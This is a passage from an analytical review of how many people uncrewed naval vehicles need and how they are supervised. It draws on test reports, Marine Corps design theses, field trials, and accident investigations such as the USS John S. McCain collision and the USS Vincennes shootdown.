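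Transferring control between two stations is harder than switching links at one. The new operator needs a working connection, the current plan, and information about the boat's faults and nearby traffic. Both operators must agree on when control passes and who holds the emergency stop. If the boat stops whenever its link fails, as APAC does, a handover that interrupts the link could leave it drifting.

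The US Navy's minesweeping USV can operate from a littoral combat ship, another suitable ship or the shore. DOT&E describes one test from shore in March 2021 and another from a ship in May and June of that year. A crew could pass both tests without transferring control of a boat between stations, so passing them wouldn't show that a transfer would go smoothly.

Multinational work makes this harder. The Royal Navy (2024) said that countries at REPMUS, an exercise in Portugal, shared responsibility for writing and carrying out mine-hunting plans. Costanzi and colleagues note that makers of uncrewed vehicles often use their own control interfaces, so a partner's operator may have to learn an unfamiliar one. Their review describes software, demonstrated at sea, that lets an operator ask about a mission in ordinary language. This could help someone taking over a vehicle if the software has information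 about the faults that matter.

### Failures that operators did not notice

In November 2019, Navy personnel in Florida operated the minesweeping USV from shore as it towed equipment that sets off mines with a magnetic field and sound. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* for fiscal 2020 reports that the sound generator failed and nobody noticed until after the test. On a real mission, a commander could have sent ships through a lane that the boat had not properly swept. DOT&E recommended a sensor to monitor the generator's output, because even attentive operators can't notice a fault that the display doesn't show.

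Mission planning introduced other hidden errors. The planner had to look up figures in paper references, such as the width of seabed each pass would cover, and type them in. The planner also lacked correct data on how sound travelled in the test area. Because the testers gave an incorrect instruction, the boat swept for mines with different characteristics from those in the approved plan. The boat can follow a flawed plan perfectly, so an operator who checks only its position will not notice these errors.

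Remote operators also could not rely on the boat's cameras and radar to avoid other vessels without help from the safety boats. This supports the SSC Pacific simulator finding that sailors missed half of the hazards visible only on camera, although DOT&E does not say how often the operators in Florida missed hazards.

More recently, sonar apparently failed to record any data on several missions during littoral combat ship crews' final mine-warfare training before deployment. The crews found out only when they tried to analyse the recordings, according to a Navy briefing described in Spendley and Johnston's *Demining Hormuz*. A simple indicator that data was reaching the disk might have saved those missions.

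The briefing also covered a runaway USV from USS Tulsa near Mexican waters. Naval News' *Unproven Littoral Combat Ships are replacing retired MCM ships in Bahrain* also reported the incident, citing a Navy official. But Johnston also writes for Naval News, so the two accounts may not be independent. Hunterbrook Media, which published his article, has an investment affiliate that can trade on its reporting, although it declared no related position at the time.

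Public reports give little data on how long sonar analysis takes. In the 2019 test of the Knifefish UUV near Boston, trained Navy operators ran 12 missions, and DOT&E reported that hardware and software faults delayed post-mission analysis. It did not publish the length of the delays. It also did not publish how many analyst hours each hour of sonar data usually requires, which a navy would need to know to decide how many analysts to send with each UUV.

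To remove false contacts from the list during the 2015 trial, the Navy made extra passes over the same seabed and compared the results. DOT&E found that this worked only in some conditions. It spared people from investigating false contacts, but the extra search hours required more launches and maintenance.

Some officers want to shorten this process. According to Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis*, they asked in 2026 for vehicles that can identify mines without input from headquarters. This could reduce the wait for analysis, but someone would still have to check that the sonar was working and that the software was reliable on the local seabed.

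### Test results from 2022 to 2026

Newer equipment seems to search for longer. Navy Times' *US Navy declares its mine countermeasures suite ready for operations* (2023) reported 230 hours of mine hunting over 33 missions in the 2022 operational test, about seven hours per mission. The 2015 vehicles ran for about four hours per launch. This is probably a real improvement, but the newer figure comes from the admiral running the programme, and testers may have counted hours differently in the two tests.

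The boat now has one remote operator for steering and another for the sonar, according to DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*. SSC Pacific had been designing for one sailor to operate two boats. Perhaps one sonar operator could serve several boats, but the published description does not justify counting only the people who steer. DOT&E also told the Navy to correct software failures and test the system again in realistic conditions.

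The minesweeping version performed worse. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* for fiscal 2022 found that the system was available only 29% of the time when operating from a littoral combat ship. Carrying a second boat would raise the chance of having at least one available to about half if their failures were independent, but to less than that in practice because both would depend on the same crane. The Navy declared the system ready for initial use in July 2022, but DOT&E judged it too unreliable for sustained minesweeping.

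Preparation takes a large part of the working day. According to the briefing that Spendley and Johnston obtained, each USV mission requires over four hours of maintenance beforehand and another hour and a half after launch to calibrate navigation and sonar. An analyst gave almost the same figures in Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), possibly from the same briefing. With a seven-hour search, preparation would take 44% of a 12.5-hour cycle, not counting the time to recover the boat and analyse its data. Operators reportedly shortened their missions because the equipment was unreliable, and with a four-hour search, preparation's share would rise to 58%.

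DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026, does not establish whether the complete mine-hunting package works. The Navy ran no operational tests of the package that year, and the previous year's report recorded none for fiscal 2024 either. The missing performance data mainly concern two systems carried by crewed helicopters, one for detecting mines and one for destroying them. The programme office does not intend to run the remaining tests.

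The package may still work despite the lack of data, and the Secretary of the Navy certified in June 2025 that the ships could replace the older minesweepers in the Middle East. Retired officers disagree, and their opinions can't replace the missing tests. One told Military Times that he was pessimistic about the Navy's ability to deal with mines. Another, who had commanded a minesweeper in the Gulf, said that people had doubted his ship too and that he expected the new equipment to succeed.

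### Who was aboard the prototypes

One of the US Navy's Overlord prototypes, a large USV, covered 4,421 nautical miles with 98% of the voyage under full autonomy. Baker and Balfour note that it still had six people aboard. If the 98% refers to distance, people had some control for about 88 nautical miles, which may well have included the most difficult parts of the voyage. Baker and Balfour do not say what the six people did, so we can't tell from this voyage how many people a routine one would need.

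The long distances reported for Sea Hunter and other medium USVs in the Pacific are also weak evidence about staffing, because a ship can cover thousands of miles under autonomous navigation while people aboard look after its engines. DARPA's newer prototype, Defiant, has no accommodation for people, which makes it easier to test whether such a ship can operate without them. Any task that six people would have done at sea must now wait for port, move ashore, be done by people from another vessel, or be made unnecessary by better design.

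Counting only sailors can also understate a USV's staffing, because contractors may do some of the work. *How US Navy experiments could get drones beyond spying and into battle* (Eckstein, 2024) describes a Navy operation in which commercial operators launched the Saildrones from Key West. The Navy would have to replace these contractors if they could not go into a war zone.

Personnel totals from large NATO exercises do not show how many people operate each autonomous vehicle. Forces News' *Autonomous Royal Navy vessel Madfox deployed on NATO exercise* reported 1,500 military and civilian personnel with 120 autonomous vehicles, or 12.5 people per vehicle. That ratio greatly overstates the number of operators per vehicle because the personnel total covers an exercise with more than 11 warships.

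In NATO's 2017 sea trial off La Spezia, Costanzi and colleagues connected an Italian UUV to a NATO sonar network used to hunt submarines, to test whether the vehicles could exchange data. They expect human monitoring to decrease as trust grows, but the trial did not test this, and a successful connection is not evidence that one person could supervise the network.

### Tasks that the designs left out

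Designers usually concentrate on what the vehicle does during its mission. In a trial, people also have to prepare the vehicle, launch it, troubleshoot it when it doesn't respond, and recover it. If nobody has the training or tools for one of these tasks, the mission stops. Trials expose these gaps well because a missing cable or manual causes a delay whether or not anyone planned to measure it.

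However, testers can leave tasks out. In the 2019 minesweeping test, they could not measure how long it took to recover, refuel and relaunch the boat. They also started the boat at the edge of the minefield and could not run it at night because of range safety rules. DOT&E therefore could not estimate how much area a crew could sweep day after day. High seas had already used up part of the schedule, and the team shrank the test area to finish its missions.

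Safety crews can hide failures as well as prevent them. If a safety boat warns the operator about another vessel, the test may record a success that the operator could not have achieved alone. In the 2015 trial, support craft towed disabled vehicles, and divers sometimes entered the water after a vehicle snagged a mooring cable or other object. In a real minefield, the support crews and divers would be in danger and might not be able to help.

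The ship also had an easier job in the trial because it did not have to clear the water it was operating in. DOT&E estimated that clearing it would have nearly tripled the time needed to complete the test field. Extra time means more watches, repairs and fatigue, so a crew that copes for a few days in safe water may be too small for a real clearance.

Secrecy makes the available evidence harder to use. The public version of DOT&E's fiscal 2021 report mentioned "maintenance issues" with the minesweeping USV. Breaking Defense's *‘Controlled’ report paints rough picture for Navy’s unmanned mine-clearing vessel* (2022) found that a restricted version gave much more detail. According to that version, maintainers could do only limited repairs because of poor documentation and often needed outside experts, and the faults had prevented the Navy from collecting substantial amounts of planned test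 data. DOT&E's acting head argued that some unclassified information could help adversaries. That argument is more convincing for mine detection rates than for the quality of repair manuals.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, has examined why the Navy finds some problems late. For *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), GAO interviewed more than 200 officials and visited test centres and squadrons. It found that decades of research had produced few established programmes, and blamed both leadership changes and requirements that the Navy finalised too early. Officials also described confusion over responsibilities, which GAO had already reported in *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022). Most of these findings concern organisation rather than operators, but finalising requirements early also causes problems for operators if nobody has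 yet tried to refuel or repair the vehicle.

A separate GAO report in January 2026 examined operational testing of Navy vessels in general. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels*, the Navy does not involve fleet organisations in planning these tests. Sailors who would have to prepare a boat at night for its next mission could point out that a daytime test with a single launch leaves out much of their job.

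## Design studies and field trials with Marines and other expeditionary users

A Marine fire team has only four people, so its drone operator may also have to carry equipment, navigate, guard one side of the position and return fire. A ship's crew can divide the work of preparing a boat, driving it and reading its sensors, but a fire team has no control room and no next watch to take over the screen. While the operator looks down at a tablet, only three people are left to keep lookout.

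Average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether the operator can cope. A drone that needs ten minutes of attention an hour looks easy to manage in the fan-out formula, but if those ten minutes come while the team is crossing open ground, the operator has to neglect either the drone or the team's safety.

### A reconnaissance team with robots

In 2013, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which experiments with new equipment and tactics, began a research programme called Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC). It aimed to give small units air and ground robots that would scout as teammates and take less work to operate. The laboratory wanted robots that could map their surroundings, avoid obstacles and diagnose their own faults, and that Marines could maintain easily. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human-Machine Integration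 Measures of Performance* (Kulisz and Sharp, 2017) describes a larger version, in which robotic carriers would transport the drones, the smaller ground robots, and the team's ammunition and food.

Students at the Naval Postgraduate School, several of them serving Marine officers, did much of the design work in their master's theses. Zach, who had served in the infantry, organised his analysis around the six planning steps that all Marines learn in basic training. The table shows how the work would be divided on a reconnaissance mission.

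| Step | Marines | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Begin planning | Enter the mission, the likely threats and what to do if the radio link fails | Receive the plan |
| Arrange reconnaissance | Mark the area to search, then pick the parts that need a closer look | The drone makes a first map |
| Make reconnaissance | Rest, apart from occasional checks | Map vegetation, water, obstacles and possible routes |
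| Complete the plan | Choose who goes and give the machines any extra tasks | Suggest routes and timings, with pictures of the ground |
| Issue the order | Brief the team and rehearse | Display the ground in three dimensions |
| Supervise | Approve sensor settings and respond to alerts | Move in formation, watch for threats and report faults |

The machines would save Marines the most effort in the third step, by doing detailed mapping that the Marines would otherwise do on foot. The Marines could then start the mission rested.

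Zach used coactive design to divide the work. He rated whether a Marine, a drone or a ground robot could do each small task alone, do it imperfectly, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. He also rated whether help from the others would be essential, useful or impossible.

Based on these ratings, Zach thought developers should concentrate their money on tasks that a drone can do alone but may do better with human help. Flight planning is one example. Once the drone has been given an area, it can plan its own path, though a Marine who sees the plan may improve it. Zach advised against trying to automate the choice of area, because a drone can't determine which ground matters to the mission, and a Marine can quickly mark it on a map.

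The rule makes sense for a programme with little money. But the ratings cover only what each team member can do, and a Marine who can answer a question from the drone may be too busy to do so. This matters little during planning in a safe place. On patrol, each task that requires a Marine could interrupt other work, and the analysis does not estimate how often this would happen.

Zach also simplified the team to one Marine, one drone and one ground robot. He left open whether every member of a real team should have a screen, and suggested a large tablet for the leader and smaller displays, without controls, for the others. Giving only the leader controls would prevent conflicting orders to the robots, but the leader, who already has the most to do, would also have the most screen work.

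### What Marines and machines had to exchange

The analysis identified five kinds of information that Marines and the machines had to exchange. Marines had to specify the area of interest and its most uncertain parts, so that the machines would search those parts first. The machines had to report what the vehicles could do, what their sensors could do, and how long the job would take.

Zach gives an example of why the exchange has to run both ways. Moving a boundary a few millimetres on a tablet looks trivial to a Marine, but it might add three hours, two passes and a refuelling stop to the drone's search. He therefore wanted the display to update the search time as the Marine dragged the line. A leader with two hours available could then drop the least important ground from the search before the drone took off, instead of discovering later that the map was incomplete.

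He proposed that fault warnings appear at the edge of the screen for a few seconds and then shrink to a small warning light. This avoids covering the map, but a Marine watching a treeline could easily miss the warning. At MARIN, most participants were slow to notice a discreet alarm even though they were sitting in front of it.

The team also needs several ways to communicate, because each one fails in some conditions. Kulisz and Sharp note that fire teams rely mainly on hand signals, which don't work well in poor visibility. Speech can give away the team's position, and gunfire can drown it out. They suggest having robots accept only a small set of spoken commands, which would make voice recognition more reliable. A vibrating device worn on the body could silently confirm that a robot had received an order. A tablet can show far more than any of these, but the operator has to look at it.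 Zach also warned that the machines' constant radio traffic could help an enemy detect the team.

### Proposed measures, and what the programme tested

Kulisz and Sharp proposed adding "two-way communication with autonomous robotics" to the Marine Corps Task List, the catalogue of tasks used to assess units. They divided this task into identifying team members, messages that a person starts and messages that a robot starts, and subdivided each by channel, such as sight or sound. Every task would have measures of performance, to check whether the team carried it out, and measures of effectiveness, to check whether this brought the mission closer to its goal. For hand signals, a measure of performance would be the share that a robot recognises, and a measure of effectiveness would be whether the patrol finds more with the robot than without it.

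Fout and Ploski (2018), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, extended the information needs and measures from the fire team to higher levels of command, such as the company. They argue that the machine must meet a standard that ensures adding it improves the team. This standard is demanding but right, because a robot could recognise every hand signal and still hinder the patrol by, for example, getting stuck in a ditch.

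The laboratory built and demonstrated parts of UTACC. After an initial proof of concept, the project team used Zach's analysis to prepare a second demonstration in 2016, but selected only a few of his requirements because time and money were short. Kulisz and Sharp report that the laboratory also ran technical assessments and developmental tests. The measures, the links to higher command and the larger team of several Marines and robots were still proposals when the students wrote about them.

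The theses therefore can't show whether UTACC reduced anyone's workload. They also don't examine how much someone on foot stops noticing nearby while operating a robot. This is the most important question for such an operator, because walking into an ambush would outweigh any time saved in mapping an objective. Researchers could test it by hiding people along a patrol route and counting how many the operator spots with and without a tablet.

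### A common checklist for small units

Marines would need a lot of training to learn a different routine for every new machine. In *Designing and Provisioning for a Consistent C2 Approach for Marine-Machine Teaming*, Miller and Boger (2019) tried to give small-unit leaders a common checklist to go through before using any uncrewed system. They also argue that small units need local radio networks and the authority to make their own decisions, because a leader who must keep asking headquarters for permission can't use the machines fully.

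They recommend judging a machine by what it adds to the unit rather than by how many people it replaces. This suits a fire team better than a control centre. If a robot takes over half of one Marine's work, the team still needs that Marine to shoot, keep watch and carry the batteries.

The checklist came from a review of existing research, not from a trial. It might catch planning mistakes like those in the Navy's 2019 minesweeping test, but it would take time, and a tired leader may tick the boxes without checking. Miller and Boger recommended applying it to more complex scenarios and studying how Marines actually use the new equipment.

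### Should a pilot also fly the drone?

Marines expect to operate from small temporary bases along coasts and on islands, with aircraft scouting the surrounding area. *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022) examines a mission in which a crewed aircraft launches a drone to look for targets while a ground station monitors it. The researchers, five US Army majors at the Naval Postgraduate School, used the same kind of analysis as Zach.

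They recommend that the aircraft's crew not normally fly the drone, because this would add to the pilots' mental load. The drone should mostly fly itself, with the ground station monitoring it. The crew would still assess its reports and decide whether to destroy a target, and would need the option of taking over the drone.

That option could be hard to use safely. The crew would probably need it when the ground station had lost contact or the drone had mishandled an emergency, possibly with enemy air defences nearby. They would have had little practice, because the arrangement is designed so that they rarely fly the drone. The recommendation also assumes a highly autonomous drone, at level 4 on a version of the SAE scale. Frizell and Weir advised against that level for warships.

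Drake and colleagues designed a simulator experiment to test whether their arrangement would help. Forty participants would form 20 two-person crews. In half the crews, the pilots would choose every waypoint for the drone. In the other half, the drone would follow a planned route and recommend changes for the pilots to approve. The researchers would measure heart rate, eye movements, and how well the crews found and engaged targets. They wanted Marine helicopter pilots but considered officer students suitable for a feasibility test.

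Their report describes the plan for this experiment but gives no results. With ten crews per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. It could easily miss a smaller but still useful reduction in workload. Giving each crew both versions, in random order, would make better use of the same pilots.

### Operating a drone from a moving vehicle or boat

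An operator in a boat or aircraft feels one vehicle move while steering another. Antonov, Domogala and Olson (2007), in *Operating an Unmanned Aerial System from a Moving Platform*, studied the effect in a Cessna 172 light aircraft because simulators can't reproduce sustained motion. Their early results matched those of a previous simulator study. Motion interfered most with control of the drone's height, and the interference was greatest when operators had both motion and visual cues from their own aircraft.

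The completed study also found that motion increased vertical error in ordinary flight but had no significant effect on sideways error. During landing, motion made operators worse at lining the drone up with the runway but did not significantly affect how well they followed the descent path. Adding only an automatic height control would therefore leave the runway alignment problem unsolved.

These results give reason to expect errors in a small boat, but they can't be used to predict the size of those errors, because a rubber raiding craft slams and rolls in ways that a light aircraft does not, and an operator aboard may be holding on with one hand. Steering errors matter less if the operator only sets waypoints. A Marine who launches a drone from a boat to fly a programmed route has to cope with the motion only while entering the route.

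Seasickness can affect even an operator who does no steering. In laboratory experiments that simulated ship motion, an artificial horizon helped people who could not see outside. An operator reading a tablet in an open boat isn't looking at the real horizon. Adding an artificial one to the tablet would be easy to try, though somebody would have to check that it didn't hide useful information.

### Flying a drone and piloting a small UUV

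Disposal technicians often inspect a suspected mine with a small tethered vehicle, and their unit may also have drones, so training one person to use both seems efficient. Thirtyacre, Cerreta and colleagues (2025), in *An Operational Field Study*, compared piloting underwater vehicles with piloting drones for the offshore energy industry. Between July and October 2024, three civilian researchers who had experience with both types piloted two small uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) around shipwrecks in Washington State and two small drones over desert in Arizona.

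| | Small UUVs | Small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 1 to 4 hours | 31 to 90 minutes |
| Link to the pilot | Cable | Radio |
| How the pilot locates the vehicle | Camera, depth and heading | Satellite positioning, and by seeing and hearing it |
| If the pilot stops steering | It drifts with the current | The multirotor drone hovers in place |
| If the link fails | It slowly floats up, if the crew has made it slightly buoyant | It flies back towards its launch point |
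| Emergencies | More complex, but usually less urgent | Simpler, but the battery soon runs out |

The researchers found the UUVs much more demanding. Without satellite positioning, the pilot had to work out the vehicle's position from a camera image and a few readings while constantly correcting for the current. The pilot also had to keep track of the cable, which could snag on a wreck. The paper is inconsistent about whether the UUVs could hold position on their own. One passage describes them as unable to, while another says their autopilots did so. The paper consistently reports that automatic depth control reduced the pilot's work.

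The researchers could switch between the two kinds of vehicle without repeated errors when the same stick did the same thing on both. When the control layouts differed, they often made several wrong inputs before the vehicle did what they wanted, which they considered unsafe in a confined space. Most of the vehicles let the user change the layout, so a unit could fix this problem for free.

Thirtyacre and colleagues suggest that training people on both drones and UUVs could reduce crew sizes, but their own account of the work makes this doubtful for UUVs. They considered one person inadequate except in shallow, still water. A fuller crew had a pilot, an observer with a second screen, someone to manage the cable, and a captain to hold the boat in position, all working at the same time. Cross-training would let a unit reassign them when it switched to drones, or cover for someone who was ill,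 but it wouldn't let one person do two of these jobs at once.

Those four jobs would occupy an entire Marine fire team. The civilian crew didn't need a lookout for enemy boats, and it chose days with less than two knots of current. Thirtyacre and colleagues didn't measure workload or errors, and the three people who judged the vehicles were their pilots. The comparison is useful for identifying tasks that a military planner might forget, such as managing the cable, but it can't show how much harder one vehicle is to operate than the other.

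### Getting cargo ashore

Supply runs are attractive for uncrewed craft because the cargo doesn't need a crew and the route may be within range of enemy missiles. In January 2026, the US Navy and Marine Corps tested autonomous lighterage (craft that carry cargo between ship and shore) in Florida. *Blount Island Supports Autonomous INLS Testing to Advance Expeditionary Logistics* (Senger, 2026) describes how engineers added autonomous navigation to a causeway ferry of a type the Navy introduced in the early 2000s. The engineer in charge said this could take sailors and Marines "out of harm's way" while moving equipment ashore.

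The test still involved quite a few people. A naval construction battalion helped operate the ferry, another unit supplied operators for utility boats, and several engineering organisations worked on the software. Many of these people would presumably not be needed in routine use. But if utility boats had to accompany the ferry to a defended beach, their crews would face the danger that the ferry's crew had avoided. Senger does not report how often anyone took control, so it is unclear how close the ferry is to working without an escort.

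Marines have also tested a cargo drone, the TRV-150C, aboard an amphibious ship. According to the U.S. Navy's *Marines conduct cargo UAS shipboard testing* (2026), it is meant to help combat logistics battalions, which supply Marines in the field. The US Department of War reported that the drone completed several launches and recoveries in two weeks. The team left shore-to-ship flights for later because it considered working from the ship harder. That is probably true of flying the drone, but handling it may be harder on shore, where a few Marines on a beach would have to receive, unload, check and return it without a ship's deck crew or workshop.

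*How The U.S. Army's 'Navy' Aims To Go More Autonomous* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Army wants up to 100 new USVs and plans to add autonomy to its existing crewed vessels. The added autonomy may reduce the crews' work, but it won't remove them from danger if they stay aboard. *US Army Helicopter Flight Puts Autonomous Barge Tech To The Test* (Schmid, 2026) describes the first landing by a military helicopter on an autonomous barge for resupply. The helicopter still has a crew, although the barge doesn't need one.

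In November 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, awarded the company Saronic an agreement to develop a low-profile supply vessel for the Marines. *Saronic to develop autonomous logistics vessel for US Marine Corps* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the project will also help the Marine Corps plan how to operate, staff and support the vessel and train people to use it. Doing this during the prototype stage is sensible because GAO found that the Navy often fixed its requirements too early. Saronic says it has tested its autonomy software over 350,000 nautical miles and 55,000 hours, but those totals cover all its vessel models. The testing is much weaker evidence about landing cargo on a beach, where Marines have to unload the vessel and get it afloat again, than about navigation.

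### Fewer people at risk, more equipment to look after

The case for accepting this extra work is that a machine can go first into the most dangerous places. *Marine Colonel Who Led Mideast Combat Deployment Wants His Own Drone Boats* (Altman, 2026) quotes the colonel as saying that "something's wrong" if the first thing through a breach isn't a robot. Losing several robots in a breach would be better than losing one Marine, even if the robots needed hours of maintenance.

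The balance is less obvious for routine jobs. Suppose a crewed supply boat exposes three people to attack for two hours, or six person-hours. An uncrewed boat would remove that exposure at sea. But if it broke down on the beach and four Marines spent an hour and a half repairing it under the same threat, their six person-hours of exposure would cancel the benefit. Reliability therefore affects safety as well as cost, and a supply boat that Marines can push off and abandon may be safer than a more capable one they have to save.

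Batteries are another burden, and a drone that flies longer could save a foot patrol more effort than better software. The multirotor drone in the civilian comparison flew for at most 31 minutes, so watching a road for 12 hours would take 24 flights, with a gap at each landing unless the team had a second drone. The team would also have to carry or recharge the batteries, and launch and recover the drone for each flight. Thirtyacre and colleagues found that the controller and laptop batteries could also end a day's work, because they lasted longer than the drone's but the crew couldn't swap them.

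Radio links and training add less obvious burdens. A relay drone can extend a team's radio range, but it also gives the team another aircraft to power and protect, and another transmitter that an enemy might locate. Learning to repair a robot also takes time away from training in first aid, navigation or shooting. A field trial could measure much of this burden by having the same units do a mission with and without the machine, and recording the person-hours under threat, the weight carried, the training required and whether they completed the mission.

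## Accident investigations

Accident investigators work backwards from one mission that went wrong, sometimes second by second, to establish what the system did, what its display showed and what the people involved believed. Field trials can show how much work a machine saves or adds, but few record what people believed.

The two best-known naval cases are USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, and USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988. Both were crewed ships, so their lessons apply to remote supervision mainly where the crew, like a USV operator, relied on a screen.

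### USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when the helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the steering was still working. The destroyer turned left across the tanker's bow, and ten sailors died in the collision. A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional controls with touchscreens, part of a navigation system that would let as few as three people run a destroyer's bridge.

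The sequence of events below comes from two official reports, *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, and the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The account of what the sailors saw and thought comes from Miller, Rose and colleagues at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, who used interviews, transcripts and a confidential Navy report.

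| Time | What the system did | What the crew could see | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:36 | Switched to backup manual mode on the captain's order | Another false alarm a minute earlier | Backup mode gave them more direct control |
| About 05:20:40 | Moved steering from the helm to the lee helm, the station beside it, and centred the rudder | A small box naming the station in control | The steering had failed |
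| About 05:22 | Slowed only the left-hand propeller shaft | A gauge with the rudder at zero, while the ship turned left | Both shafts were slowing |
| 05:23:01 to 05:23:27 | Moved steering to the aft station, back to the bridge, then aft again | A rudder reading of 33° left at the aft station | The red button on the bridge sent control aft |
| 05:23:58 | – | The tanker's bow | – |

The captain chose backup mode because he had stopped trusting the automation. The system had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering and most of them quickly fixed. In normal mode, the system moved steering to another station only after sailors at both stations had pressed a button. Backup mode dropped this check so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could take over immediately if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain's distrust was reasonable, but nobody had made the risk of backup mode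 clear to him, and he didn't know that choosing it removed the check.

At 05:19 the commanding officer noticed that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor, at the lee helm, to take over speed. Someone also transferred steering to the lee helm. The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to stay on course. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to drift left. Both sailors' screens showed which station had control, but in green text only slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document.

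Moving speed control between stations also uncoupled the two propeller shafts. The sailor at the lee helm remembered ticking the box to rejoin them, but according to the ship's logs they stayed separate. When the captain ordered 10 knots, the left shaft slowed while the right one kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which swung the ship harder to the left. The captain and his second-in-command kept looking for a steering fault because the steering had so often given trouble before.

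The helm and the aft station each had a large red button that transferred steering to the station where it was pressed. Many of the crew thought it transferred steering to the back of the ship. When an officer ordered the aft station to take over, sailors pressed the buttons at both stations, and steering control moved three times in under half a minute. According to findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that pressing the bridge button when the helmsman first called out would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision.

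Official accounts differ on why the rudder was 33 degrees to the left. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau says that after a steering test at the aft station, nobody returned the rudder to zero before changing mode. The US Navy blames the aft helmsman for taking control without first checking the rudder's position.

The tanker's master also had poor information. The McCain was not broadcasting its identity and position, and his radar would not lock on to it. He assumed that a warship was fast enough to pass safely ahead of him. At about 05:22 the destroyer switched on two red lights, the signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre. He saw them, but could not say when, and neither ship sounded the danger signal. A USV in trouble has nobody aboard to give these signals, and its operator may be as busy as the McCain's bridge team, so the boat should send them automatically.

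### Training and fatigue on the McCain

The chief petty officer who had to train the crew on the new controls had himself received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times. Several of the sailors handling the steering that morning were on loan from a cruiser with a different system. The NTSB found that the written instructions on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

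The NTSB also judged that the bridge crew were acutely fatigued, particularly the sailor at the lee helm. The captain had planned to bring in a larger team with specialist ship handlers at 06:00, although his navigator and second-in-command wanted it earlier. The US Navy considers that a collision would have been unlikely if the larger team had been in place well before the ship entered the strait. Miller and colleagues report that the captain delayed partly to give his sailors another hour of rest. He had heard that some of the crew of USS Fitzgerald, which had collided with a merchant ship two months earlier, had been working 100-hour weeks. The supervisor of an understaffed control centre would face the same choice between a tired team and a small one.

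### What carries over to a remote control centre

Several stations may be able to control one USV, for example a host ship, a shore centre and a small boat nearby. If the shore centre loses its link, another station should be able to take control of the USV without waiting for permission. But this also means that a station could take control by accident. One compromise is to allow such takeovers but announce them at both stations with a spoken alert that names the new controller. The spoken alerts in SSC Pacific's final interface are some reason to think that operators would notice.

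A transfer of control should also leave the vehicle doing exactly what it was doing before, which control engineers call a bumpless transfer. The McCain's rudder centred and its shafts uncoupled merely because control had moved, so the crew had to diagnose a new problem when they were least sure who was in charge. In sea trials of USVs, testers could check for bumpless transfer by transferring control during a turn.

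The case for physical controls applies less fully to USVs. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's view that mechanical throttles give the operator "immediate and tactile feedback". The Navy decided to put them on new destroyers and refit 32 existing ships. A USV supervisor who only sets waypoints has little use for a throttle, but a supervisor who has to take over and drive the boat through traffic might benefit from it as much as a helmsman would.

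The McCain's bridge team could feel the ship turning, see the tanker and talk to one another, but they still did not regain control in time. A remote team would have a narrower and possibly delayed view. However, its boat might be able to keep avoiding traffic by itself while people work out which of them is controlling it.

### USS Vincennes

The McCain's crew overlooked correct information in small type. On the Vincennes, people read correct information and reported something different.

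On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a military code associated with F-14 fighters. The captain believed an F-14 was attacking and fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board.

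The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and fixation on the task had probably led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The crew were in a gun battle and expected an air attack. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, the others could fit each later report to that identification. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

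The display made the mistake easier to make because the large screens that the senior officers watched did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show climb or descent on the large screens. A system can work as designed and still require a person under stress to do a critical calculation. A USV display would have the same flaw if it showed the distance to another vessel but not whether that distance was growing or shrinking.

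Fear is less of a factor in remote operation. The crew of the Vincennes thought they had minutes to live, while an operator ashore is in no danger from an aircraft approaching a USV. The operator can also risk waiting, because a mistake would lose only a boat, though this argument is weaker if the boat is protecting a ship with people aboard. A shared interpretation of events may influence a control room team just as strongly, since its members also hear one another's reports and have even less chance of looking at the contact directly.

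### An uncrewed aircraft that had not landed

The closest well-documented parallel to remote supervision of a USV is the crash of WK050, a British Watchkeeper surveillance drone, at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues used the official accident report to reconstruct how the ground station crew came to cut the engine of an aircraft that was flying normally.

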